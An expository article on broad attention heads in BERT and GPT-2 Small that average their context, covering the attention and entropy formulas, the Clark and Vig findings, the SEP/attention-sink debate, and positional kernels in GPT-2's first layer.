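# Attention heads that average their context: bag-of-words summaries in BERT and how later layers can use them

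## Attention heads, MLP layers and bags of words

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Some attention heads focus on one or two words. Broad heads spread their attention over much of the text, so their output is close to an average of the surrounding words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described broad heads in BERT, a language model from Google.

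Broad heads are relevant to how a model detects what kind of text it is processing, because each word is only weak evidence of that and the evidence adds up over the whole passage. Looking up a single word is easier. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Transformers* (2025), the verb is plural because of one earlier word, so a head only has to find "keys". But no single word makes a passage British, religious or about astronomy. "Colour" can appear in an American's quotation from an English novel, and "star" in a piece about Hollywood.

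Language models register such things early in their processing. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found single units in the first layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small that respond to British English, religious texts, astronomy and computer code. How a first-layer unit could do this depends on the input it receives.

### The residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it holds a learned list of numbers, the token's embedding, and it starts by placing the right embedding at each position. Attention takes no account of order on its own, so the model also has to add some information about position. BERT and GPT-2 do this with a second set of learned vectors, the position embeddings, one for the first place in the sequence, one for the second, and so on. In GPT-2 the vector at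 position i therefore starts as

x_i = embedding of token i + embedding of position i

From then on, every attention head and every MLP layer computes a new vector for the position and adds it to what is already there. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. In BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 numbers at each position.

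A step called LayerNorm keeps these numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. GPT-2 does this to a copy of the stream just before each component uses it. BERT follows the 2017 transformer design and normalises the stream itself after each addition, which rescales the running total each time.

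### One attention head, with numbers

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives the position a query, a key and a value vector:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position j within its reach (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). It turns these scores into attention weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to add up the value vectors:

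s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key, 64 in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the parameters. Clark and colleagues leave out the division when they write the formula for BERT. This doesn't change what the head can compute, since the query matrix can absorb a constant factor. The sum in the second line is the softmax denominator, which makes the attention weights at each position add up to one.

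Suppose a toy attention head processes the three-token text "grey London fog". Each key has four numbers, each value vector has two, and the query at "fog" is (1, 1, 0, 2).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (÷ √4) | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 0) |
| London | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 2) |
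| fog | (1, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

The softmax denominator is 2.72 + 7.39 + 1.00 = 11.11, and dividing each exponential by it gives weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. "London" gets about two thirds of the weight in the output for "fog". The first number of that output is 0.245 × 4 + 0.665 × 0 + 0.090 × 2 = 1.16, and the second is 1.51.

If the three keys were identical instead, the scores would be equal, each weight would be one third, and the output would be (2, 1.33), the plain average of the three value vectors. A broad head is close to this second case.

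In these formulas, the query and key matrices determine where a head attends. The value matrix determines what the head copies, together with an output matrix W_O that turns the head's short result back into a vector as wide as the residual stream. If the value vector of "London" were changed to (0, 20), the head would copy different content from the same place, in the same proportion. Changing the key of "London" instead would change how much of the same content the head copies. Elhage and colleagues base their analysis of attention on this separation between where a head attends and what it copies.

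They note in a footnote that the weight on "London" also depends on the other tokens, because their scores enter the denominator. Replacing "grey" with a token that scores 3 lowers the weight on "London" from 0.665 to about 0.26, though its own score is unchanged. Once the weight is fixed, however, what "London" contributes depends only on the vector at its own position. In the first layer, that vector holds only the token and its place in the sequence. In later layers, it also holds what earlier heads have added there.

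A layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the heads' outputs and multiply the result by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues saw averaging as a drawback because mixing many positions together causes "reduced effective resolution", and they offered multiple heads as the remedy. Resolution surely matters for finding the plural noun in a sentence, but it may matter less for distinguishing kinds of text, such as a sermon and a star catalogue.

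### MLP neurons

The other half of a layer consists of MLP neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position and passes the result through a nonlinear function:

a_i = f(w · x_i + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. In the original transformer, f(z) is max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother curve with a similar shape. The neuron then adds its own vector, scaled by a_i, to the residual stream. BERT-base has 3,072 such neurons in every layer, four times the dimension of the residual stream.

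The formula contains x_i and no other position. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the MLP layer acts on each position "separately and identically", with the same weights everywhere in the text. So if a neuron's activity at "fog" changes when someone swaps "London" for "Boston", an attention head must have carried the difference there. Attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so even a first-layer neuron can respond to the surrounding text.

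In the toy head, changing only the attention weights can change whether an MLP neuron is active. One such neuron gives weight 1 to the first number of the head's output and weight −1 to the second, ignoring LayerNorm and everything else in the stream. With the focused attention weights in the table, the neuron's sum is 1.16 − 1.51 = −0.35, so its activation is zero. With the same tokens and value vectors but equal attention weights, the sum is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, so the neuron is active.

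### BERT and GPT-2 Small

Most of what researchers know about broad heads and the neurons that use them comes from two models that differ in ways that matter for averaging.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that reads in both directions, so a head at any position can attend to every token before and after it. The version that Clark and colleagues studied, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), 110 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

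Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks at once. In the first, they picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random and had the model predict them from the tokens on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged, so that the model would not depend on a symbol that never appears in later use. In the second task, the model received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the cases it did, and in the other half it was a random passage from the corpus. The trained model gets this right 97% to 98% of the time. A random passage is usually about something else, so the second task presumably rewards the model for collecting information about the topic of a whole passage, though it is almost certainly not the only thing that does.

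The second task also explains several features of BERT's input. Every input begins with a special classification token, CLS, and the model makes its next-passage prediction from the vector at that position. A separator token, SEP, marks the end of each passage. In addition to its token and position embeddings, each position receives a segment embedding, which indicates whether the token belongs to the first or second passage.

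GPT-2 Small is close to BERT-base in size. It has 124 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT-base (Riemenschneider, 2024). It has 12 layers with 12 heads each (McCormick, 2025), so its first layer has as many heads as BERT-base's. But GPT-2 predicts the next token, and its heads can attend only to the current token and those before it. The usual way to enforce this is to set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero.

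The difference in direction determines which tokens a head can average. If a head in BERT gave every token equal weight, it would send the same vector to every position, a summary of the entire input. In GPT-2, a head that weighted all available tokens equally would summarize only the text so far. Its output at the tenth token would average over ten tokens and would change with each new token.

The two papers number layers differently. Clark and colleagues count from 1, so their head 8-10 is head 10 in the eighth layer. Gibson counts from 0, so neuron 0.508, the one for astronomy, is in the first layer.

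### Bags of words

Long before transformers, a simple method that ignored word order worked well for sorting texts by topic or language. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a bag of words as an unordered set of words that keeps only how often each one occurs. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same bag, with "the" twice and "dog", "bit" and "man" once each. The bag for the textbook's example film review contains "it" six times, "I" five times and "love" once, but doesn't show what the reviewer loved.

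The reason for accepting such a loss was practical. To estimate how probable every possible arrangement of words is under each topic, one would need an enormous number of parameters and more training text than anyone could collect. With the order gone, a classifier needs just one number per word and topic. The naive Bayes classifier, which Maron invented in 1961 for assigning subject categories, scores a class c for a text with words w_1, w_2 and so on as

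log P(c) + Σ_i log P(w_i | c)

where P(c) is how common the class is, and P(w_i | c) is how often the word occurs in texts of that class. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score wherever it stands, and the class with the highest total wins. Jurafsky and Martin call any method that decides by a weighted sum of this kind a linear classifier.

They work through an example by hand, in which a classifier trained on three negative and two positive film reviews, each a few words long, has to judge "predictable with no fun". It drops "with", which doesn't appear in the training reviews, and scores the rest 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive. Negative is the right answer, although the classifier has no way to connect "no" with "fun". The approach is even better suited to identifying topic and language, because there the choice of words carries most of the evidence. A page full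 of "orbit", "telescope" and "galaxy" is probably about astronomy whatever the word order, and a few dozen common words are usually enough to tell Dutch from Danish.

A broad attention head followed by an MLP neuron could work much like a linear classifier on a bag of words. The head averages the tokens' value vectors, so its output, like a bag of words, depends on how often each token occurs. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such heads as roughly a "bag-of-vectors", a sum or average of token vectors rather than a list of counts. The neuron then takes a weighted sum of the average's components, as a linear classifier does with word counts.

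## How broad attention heads were found in BERT

Jesse Vig, a research scientist at the Palo Alto Research Center, came across a broad head while looking at pictures of BERT's attention. He had adapted a visualisation tool to draw a line from each token to the tokens it attended to, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. In *Deconstructing BERT*, he ran the uncased version of BERT-base, which lowercases all text, on two short sentences, "I went to the store." and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." He described six patterns. For example, in some heads each word attended to the next or previous word, and in others most of the attention went to the special tokens CLS and SEP.

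None of the six patterns was an average over the text. Vig described that pattern in a follow-up post, *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, which KDnuggets ran in March 2019. In the first head of the first layer, he saw attention "divided fairly evenly across all words in the same sentence". He called the result a "Bag-of-Words embedding" because the head nearly averages the embeddings of the sentence's words (strictly, their value vectors).

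The head attends to words in the same sentence. Vig's first sentence has eight tokens, including CLS and the SEP at its end. If the head spreads its attention evenly over them, each gets 12.5%, and every word in the sentence receives the same summary, which includes nothing about the strawberries in the second sentence. The head can distinguish the two sentences because their tokens have different segment embeddings, which influence the queries and keys.

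Vig thought the head gave each word some information about its whole sentence. He based this on this one head, which he judged by eye. In the first post, he had compared data visualisations to Rorschach tests and asked readers to take his interpretations "only as preliminary observations".

### The entropy study

Clark and colleagues measured attention in all 144 heads of BERT-base. They released their paper in June 2019 and presented it that August at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Florence on interpreting language models. They cite Vig's visualisation tool as related work and note that he did no quantitative analysis.

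"What Does BERT Look At? An Analysis of BERT's Attention" (Clark et al., 2019) used 1,000 random segments from Wikipedia, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. It kept the input format from BERT's training but masked no words.

Some heads turned out to attend mainly to a neighbouring token. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. To find out which heads focus on a few words and which spread their attention over many, Clark and colleagues computed the average entropy of each head's attention weights. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, write out the formula for attention entropy in a study of GPT-2 Small from the same month:

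H_i = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

The entropy of a head's attention at position i is the negative sum of each attention weight times its logarithm, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when all the attention falls on one token and reaches its maximum, log N, when all N tokens get the same weight. A head with an entropy of H nats is as spread out as one that attends evenly to e^H tokens and ignores the rest.

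The toy head that processed "grey London fog" had weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Its entropy is 0.83 nats, the same as for even attention over 2.3 tokens. With equal weights the entropy would be 1.10 nats, or three tokens. For a segment of 128 tokens, the scale runs as follows:

| Attention at one position | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of evenly attended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 1 |
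| Even over 10 tokens | 2.30 | 10 |
| Half on one token, the rest even over the other 127 | 3.11 | 23 |
| Even over 64 tokens | 4.16 | 64 |
| Even over all 128 tokens | 4.85 | 128 |

A head's maximum entropy depends on the length of the text, so entropies from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. On Vig's eight-token sentence, a head that attended equally to every token would have an entropy of only 2.08 nats.

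Clark and colleagues computed the entropies first and then averaged them, which is the correct order. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, warns against averaging the attention weights first and then computing the entropy. If a head attends to a single token in every text, but at a different position each time, its averaged weights would look broad even though its entropy is zero in each text.

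Clark and colleagues found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, have very broad attention, and that the first layer has heads with particularly high entropy. These heads typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention. They conclude that the output of these heads is "roughly a bag-of-vectors representation of the sentence".

The 10% limit is loose. In a segment of 128 tokens, an even share is less than 0.8%, so a word with 10% gets about thirteen times that. The limit guarantees only that a head attends to at least ten words, which corresponds to an entropy of at least 2.30 nats, so a head could meet it and ignore the other 118 tokens. The limit does exclude the head in the table that puts half of its attention on one token and scatters the rest. At 3.11 nats, that head looks fairly broad by entropy alone, but half of its output comes from a single value vector.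 The paper reports only that "some" heads are broad, without giving a count or a threshold for qualifying.

Clark and colleagues also compared the attention weights of every pair of heads and found that heads in the same layer tend to be alike. They suspected some redundancy and suggested that it might come from attention dropout, a training technique that sets some attention weights to zero at random. But broad heads needn't be redundant even if their attention weights match. Each has its own value matrix, so two heads that attend evenly to the same paragraph can still send different averages to the residual stream.

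### Whether the two accounts describe the same head

Clark and colleagues illustrate broad attention with head 1-1, the first head of the first layer. Vig's example, "Layer 0, Head 0", is at the same place in the network, since he counted from zero and they counted from one.

They may still not refer to the same head, because Google released BERT-base in a cased and an uncased version. Training starts from random numbers, so head numbers within a layer don't correspond between separately trained models. Vig used the uncased version. Clark and colleagues say that one of their results "occurs for the uncased BERT model" as well, which suggests that their main results come from the cased one. But the example commands in their code repository, *attention analysis*, use the uncased model, and the script converts text to lower case by default.

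A second pair of examples makes the uncased model more likely. For attention to the next token, Vig shows Layer 2, Head 0, and Clark and colleagues show head 3-1, which is again the same position. The match in the first layer could be luck, since several heads there may be broad and anyone browsing the heads starts with the first. Luck is a less likely explanation in the third layer, where Clark and colleagues found only one head that puts more than half its attention on the next token. Even if two different models both had such a head in that layer, the head numbers would match only about one time in twelve. So the two broad heads are very probably the same one.

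If they are, head 1-1 averages less text than a reader might expect if they take "broadly attending over the whole sentence", the phrase in Clark and colleagues' abstract, to mean the whole input. BERT's designers used "sentence" for any stretch of text, and in the Wikipedia segments it was a paragraph. A head that stays within one of two equally long paragraphs has about 64 tokens to attend to, so its entropy can't rise above about 4.16 nats. A word in the first paragraph would receive a summary of that paragraph only. Vig's later paper on his tool, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), also describes the pattern in BERT as attention within a sentence, and shows it next to a different head that links words across the two sentences.

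### Broad attention from the classification token

Clark and colleagues repeated the measurement for the CLS token alone. In most layers, the average entropy from CLS was close to the average over all positions. The exception was the last layer, where it was 3.89 nats, as spread out as even attention over about 49 tokens, or more than a third of a full segment.

Clark and colleagues explain this by BERT's second training task, next-passage prediction, which uses the final vector at CLS. The last layer's heads are the last that can bring information there from other positions, so attending broadly over both passages would be useful. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to compare BERT with a similar model trained only to fill in masked words. If CLS attended just as broadly in that model's last layer, the second task could hardly be the reason.

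The value of 3.89 nats also seems to be an average over the layer's twelve heads. The same average could result if six heads spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens and the other six spread theirs evenly over about 19.

The last layer also averages different information from head 1-1. By the twelfth layer, eleven rounds of attention have added information from elsewhere in the text to every position. An average at that depth ignores the order of the vectors, but it isn't a bag of words because the vectors can already contain information about word order and grammar.

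### The dispute over SEP

The separator token, SEP, could also carry a summary of a sentence to its words. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. A 128-token segment has two SEP tokens, which would together get 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, so they get more than 32 times an even share.

Vig suggested in both posts that this might be a way to pass sentence-level information to individual words. Attention would have to collect a summary at the SEP position, and other heads would have to copy it to the rest of the sentence. The words would then have much the same information that a broad head gives them directly.

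Clark and colleagues discuss the same idea, without attributing it to Vig, and doubt it. They argue that if SEP collected a summary, heads would have to attend broadly from the SEP position. Instead, more than 90% of the attention from SEP goes to itself or the other SEP token.

Clark and colleagues also looked at how heads with a known function behave on words it doesn't apply to. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs. The most-attended word is the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset, such as two places to the left. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP in this head. The softmax makes the attention weights from each position add up to one, even if no word in the text is relevant. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to SEP is a "no-op", an instruction that does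 nothing.

To investigate further, they computed how much BERT's loss on the masked-word task would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, these gradients become very small for SEP. The formula for a head's output shows what that means. Since o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, the gradient for one attention weight is

∂L/∂α_ij = g_i · v_j

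where L is the loss and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. The result is close to zero if the value vector of SEP is very short, or if it points in a direction that makes no difference to the prediction. It is also close to zero if the head's output at that position hardly matters at all. In each case, attending a little more to SEP adds almost nothing of use, as the no-op idea predicts.

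The argument based on where SEP itself attends is weaker than it looks. If head 1-1 attends as evenly from SEP as it does from ordinary words, SEP would hold a summary of its paragraph after the first layer, and no later head would need to attend broadly from SEP to build one. The 90% figure can't be true of a head that attends this evenly, so it presumably describes the layers in which SEP gets most of the attention.

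The gradients are better evidence because they concern what the heads receive from SEP. But they come from the masked-word task alone, and a summary of each passage would probably be most useful for the other task, deciding whether the passages belong together. They also apply only to small changes in one weight while the others stay fixed, which can't happen in a real head. If SEP has half of the attention and is removed, every other weight doubles. Attention to SEP can therefore affect a head's output by weakening it, even when it adds nothing.

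Overall, the evidence favours Clark and colleagues for BERT's middle layers, though they offered the no-op explanation as speculation and didn't examine what the vector at SEP contains. Their explanation has since become the usual one. Researchers now call tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning "attention sinks". The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts SEP and CLS in BERT among them and explains them as places for surplus attention. But it also describes BERT's special tokens as "global semantic aggregators", which is closer to Vig's idea.

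GPT-2 and its successors have no SEP token between passages, and their heads use the first token much as BERT's heads use SEP. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2 Small's attention goes to the first token of a sentence, and for some heads the average is above 97%. They called this "null attention" and thought that tokens attend there by default when nothing else is relevant. By June 2019, then, Vig's view of GPT-2 was very similar to Clark and colleagues' view of BERT. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains these attention sinks as a way to prevent mixing between tokens, which would make a head that attends to a sink nearly the opposite of a broad head.

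Experiments on larger models also provide a kind of evidence that the BERT study lacked. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers switched off single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing the heads that attend most to the first token changed the results very little. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) builds the no-op reading into its method. Its census of the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B leaves attention to sinks out of every total and records it separately as each head's "rate of abstention". Neither paper shows what SEP does in BERT, but they make the no-op reading easier to believe.

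### What the entropies leave open

Clark and colleagues' paper is mostly about grammar and covers broad heads in eight sentences and one plot. Clark and colleagues could check the heads that specialise in grammar by comparing their attention weights with sentences in which linguists had marked the correct answers. They had no such check for the broad heads, so the bag-of-vectors description is based only on the attention weights.

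The inference is reasonable but limited. If a head's weights are nearly equal, its output is close to the average of the value vectors. But longer value vectors contribute more to that average, even when the weights are equal. Clark and colleagues also didn't test what the output contains, for instance by trying to recover from it which words were in the paragraph. They did train classifiers on BERT, but to predict grammatical structure from its attention weights.

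They also did not test whether any later part of BERT uses the average. They cite other researchers' work in which many heads were removed from trained models with little damage, and concede that there "might not be much to explain" about some heads. A broad head could be one of those. The TabPFN study gives an example of how entropy can mislead about whether a head is used. Two heads in that model's first layer had almost the same low entropy, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the study concludes that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it. There is no obvious reason why broad attention should be a better guide. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which cites the BERT study as an example of research on attention patterns, also urges caution about treating such patterns as explanations.

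Other researchers had raised a similar objection by showing that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing a model's prediction. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, whether or not it always used that knowledge. This reply works well for a head that finds direct objects, since a head is very unlikely to do that by accident. It works less well for even attention, because a head also attends evenly when its scores are all close to zero, and it needn't have learned anything for that to happen.

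Vig's observation is less systematic than the entropy measurements, but it adds information they can't provide. The head he described attends evenly within one sentence and very little to the other. If its attention scores had all been near zero, it would have attended evenly to both. The head must have learned to distinguish the two sentences in training, which suggests that its broad attention is more than a lack of preference. But this doesn't show that the average is useful to the rest of the model.

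### Later measurements

A year later, a second group found the same pattern by layer in BERT's heads. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) compares attention to a classic model of memory and sorts heads by how many tokens they average over. BERT's first layer consists mostly of heads that average over a very large number of tokens. The paper suggests that simple averaging operations could replace these heads. This is a stronger claim than any in Clark and colleagues' passage, and researchers can test it by changing the model.

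GPT-2 Small has at least one similar head, in its first layer. Vig and Belinkov show that it spreads attention roughly evenly over all previous tokens, whatever the words are. On average, only 10% of its attention connects words in a direct grammatical relation.

Their entropies aren't comparable with those for BERT, though, because they treat sinks differently. They left out attention to the first token and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, and they skipped positions that gave the first token more than 90% of their attention. Clark and colleagues describe no such steps. For example, a head might give half of its attention to the two SEP tokens and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 126 tokens of a segment. With SEP included, its entropy is 3.46 nats, equivalent to about 32 tokens. Leaving SEP out raises the entropy to 4.84 nats, almost the maximum, because it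 then measures only how evenly the head attends to the actual words.

Broad heads can also appear in higher layers. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) applied the same entropy measure to image models. In a model trained on labelled pictures, some heads in the lower layers were very focused and most heads in the higher layers were broad, the reverse of BERT. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a task much like BERT's masked-word task, had both focused and broad heads in every layer. So the masked-word task alone probably doesn't explain why BERT's broadest heads are in its lower layers.

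Two studies from 2026 report entropies in newer language models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) identifies four heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, whose entropy stayed high across eleven tasks. All four are in the first two layers, which resembles the pattern in BERT, but they may not be averaging their context. The paper's threshold for high entropy is 0.5, which in nats would correspond to even attention over fewer than two tokens, and it describes the heads as attending selectively to tokens that are relevant for reasoning. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses a much higher threshold of 4.0 in an experimental model that runs the same layers six times. Of the model's 100 heads, 7 count as broad by this measure, while 86 fit none of the paper's special categories. The heads behaved largely the same way in all six passes.

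Nobody appears to have published attention entropies for the individual heads of ModernBERT or other recent text encoders. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024) introduced ModernBERT as a drop-in replacement for BERT, in versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters. The closest work, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), studies models that learn to fill in masked parts of protein sequences, and uses each head's entropy to help distinguish types of heads. Heads that attend to positions a fixed distance away, or that detect repeated stretches, typically have lower entropy than the others.

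The one relevant measurement for text is of a different quantity, the amount of attention an encoder's start token gives to each stretch of a document. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) measures this in mGTE, which turns a long document into a single vector taken from the start token, much as BERT's second task uses CLS. The first stretch, tokens 2 to 129, gets the most attention, with slight rises in the middle and towards the end. An average with those weights would represent the opening of a document better than the rest. Clark and colleagues' segments were only as long as that first stretch, and an entropy of 3.89 nats does not show where in the text the attention falls.

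## How a head keeps its attention spread out

The softmax responds only to differences between scores. At any position i, the ratio of the weights on two tokens j and l is

α_ij / α_il = exp(s_ij − s_il)

A head therefore attends evenly when its scores barely differ, whether they are all near 0 or all near 10. A token that scores 0.1 above another gets 11% more weight. A difference of 1 gives it 2.7 times as much weight, and a difference of 5 gives it 148 times as much.

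Different keys can get equal scores. With the query (2, 0), the keys (3, 5) and (3, −7) both score 6, because they differ only in their second number, which is multiplied by the query's 0. So a head can have a different key for every word in the vocabulary and still average all the words.

Score differences also matter less in longer texts. Suppose all tokens have the same score except one, which scores higher. To get 10% of the attention, about the most that BERT's broad heads give to any one word, its score must be 2.6 higher than the others in a 128-token segment and 4.7 higher in a 1,024-token text, the longest that GPT-2 accepts.

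To average over one region and ignore the rest, a head needs scores at two levels, high inside the region and low outside it. If 64 of 128 tokens score 5 higher than the other 64, they get 99.3% of the attention and share it equally. One component of the score has to mark the region, while the other components stay nearly constant across tokens.

### BERT's sentence-wide head

In BERT-base, each head's queries and keys have 64 components, and the attention score is the sum of the 64 products divided by 8. Vig extended his tool to show each product separately. He calls the components "neurons", but they aren't MLP neurons. In the head that spreads its attention over a single sentence, Vig found that two to four products dominate the sum. These products are high when the query and the key come from the same sentence and strongly negative when they don't.

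A toy version with three dominant components, for a query in the first sentence, looks like this:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Sum of products | Score (÷ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3 | −3 | 3 | | |
| Key in the same sentence | 3 | −3 | 3 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Key in the other sentence | −3 | 3 | −3 | −27 | −3.4 |

The two scores differ by 6.75, so each word in the query's own sentence gets about 850 times the weight of a word in the other sentence.

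Vig traces the signs to the segment embeddings. Leaving normalisation aside, a first-layer key in BERT is the sum of a token part, a position part and a segment part, and the segment part is the same for every word of a sentence. For a query q_i in the first sentence, the segment embeddings s_A and s_B raise the scores of its own sentence over the other's by

q_i · W_K (s_A − s_B) / 8

This has to be a large positive number for queries from the first sentence and a large negative one for queries from the second, so the queries have to depend on the segment too. Since BERT has only two segment embeddings, a single component that changes sign between them could be enough.

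If this account is right, the head tells sentences apart only by their segment embeddings, and full stops make no difference. A simple test, which Vig doesn't report trying, would be to give one word in the first sentence the second sentence's segment embedding and see whether the other words in the first sentence stop attending to it.

In the sentence-wide head, the remaining 60 or so products must also stay small, or particular words would get more attention than others. Vig gives no numbers for these products, but the nearly even attention he saw suggests they are small.

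The same arrangement can produce very narrow attention. In a head that attends mostly to SEP (Layer 7, Head 3), Vig found that the keys of the two SEP tokens have large values in a few components, and that the queries of the other words match them in those components. Both this head and the sentence-wide head rely on a small, fixed set of components. In the SEP head, only two tokens have keys that match the queries this way, so they get nearly all of the attention, whereas in the sentence-wide head the keys of a whole sentence match.

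In GPT-2, attention instead concentrates on the first position, forming an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that attention sinks don't generally require any one component of GPT-2's mechanism, because other models have sinks without it. Broad attention may well have several causes too. GPT-2 has no segment embeddings, so its broad heads can't work the way BERT's sentence-wide head does.

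Attending to the next word takes more components. In BERT's next-word head (Layer 2, Head 0), Vig found that the products of the query for "the" and the key for "store", the next word, are strongly positive in most of the 64 components. For other words, some products are positive and some negative. The active components also change from one position to the next, as he shows for positions 2, 8 and 14.

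Vig's explanation is that the head has to find one position among 512, and each query has to match a different key. Nine components, each positive or negative, could give 512 positions different labels. But labels that differ in only one sign would have similar scores, so some of the attention would go to the wrong words. With many components, the products for a wrong position largely cancel. The head gets its information from the position embeddings.

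### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

In GPT-2's first layer, a key depends on just two things, the token and its position. Gibson separates their effects, which would be easy without LayerNorm. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j and p_j the embedding of the position itself, both shifted so that their entries average zero. One can fold LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the surrounding matrices. The key is then

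k_j = √d · W_K (e_j + p_j) / |e_j + p_j|

where d is the width of the residual stream. The numerator is a token part plus a position part. But the length in the denominator depends on both, so the key as a whole doesn't split into two parts.

Gibson gets around this with an approximation. Token and position embeddings in GPT-2 Small are nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity is below 0.15 at every position), and the length of the position embeddings changes slowly along the text. For a head attending from position i, he writes the key as k_j ≈ E_j + P_j, with

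E_j = √d · W_K (e_j + p_i) / |e_j + p_i|

P_j = √d · W_K (p_j − p_i) / √(|p_j|² + R²)

The content part, E_j, treats the token as if it were at position i. The position part, P_j, doesn't depend on the token, because R is a constant, the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths.

The position part is the cruder of the two because P_j doesn't account for how the true length |e_j + p_j| depends on the token. At a fixed position, this length varies by about 20% in either direction. Subtracting p_i limits the error by making P_j zero at the current position and small nearby. Errors nearby would matter most, because most first-layer heads put most of their attention on the last 50 tokens.

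Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, a sum of two parts becomes a product of two factors:

α_ij ≈ K_ij c_j / Σ_l K_il c_l

Here c_j = exp(q_i · E_j / √d_k) is the content factor, which depends on the token at j and on the attending token and its position. K_ij is the positional kernel, the softmax of q_i · P_j / √d_k over all available positions. It is the attention pattern the head would have if all the tokens were identical.

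In the "grey London fog" example, the kernel at "fog" might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If "London" has a content factor of 2 and the other two words have 1, the products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives attention weights of 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38. If all three content factors were 2, they would cancel, and the weights would equal the kernel.

A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small is therefore broad if and only if its kernel is broad and its content factors don't differ much. A head with a broad kernel can still put nearly all of its attention on one word if that word's content factor is large enough.

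Gibson tested the approximation on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, at every position in each text. For each position he added up the absolute differences between the true and approximate weights and halved the total, which gives the share of attention that the approximation puts on the wrong tokens. This share was typically about 5% for the six heads he went on to study.

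That is accurate enough to show which part of a text a head averages, but less so for single words. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, each gets 2%, so a 5% error equals the weight of two and a half tokens. Gibson argues that this is tolerable for neurons that add up evidence from many tokens, as long as moving 5% of the attention can't change their output drastically.

### Where the kernels come from

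Gibson finds three types of kernel in the first layer. Local kernels put most of their weight on the nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread it over a longer stretch, and uniform kernels give every earlier position about the same weight. Their shape depends only weakly on the current token and tends to move with the current position, so a token ten places back gets about the same weight from position 300 as from position 500.

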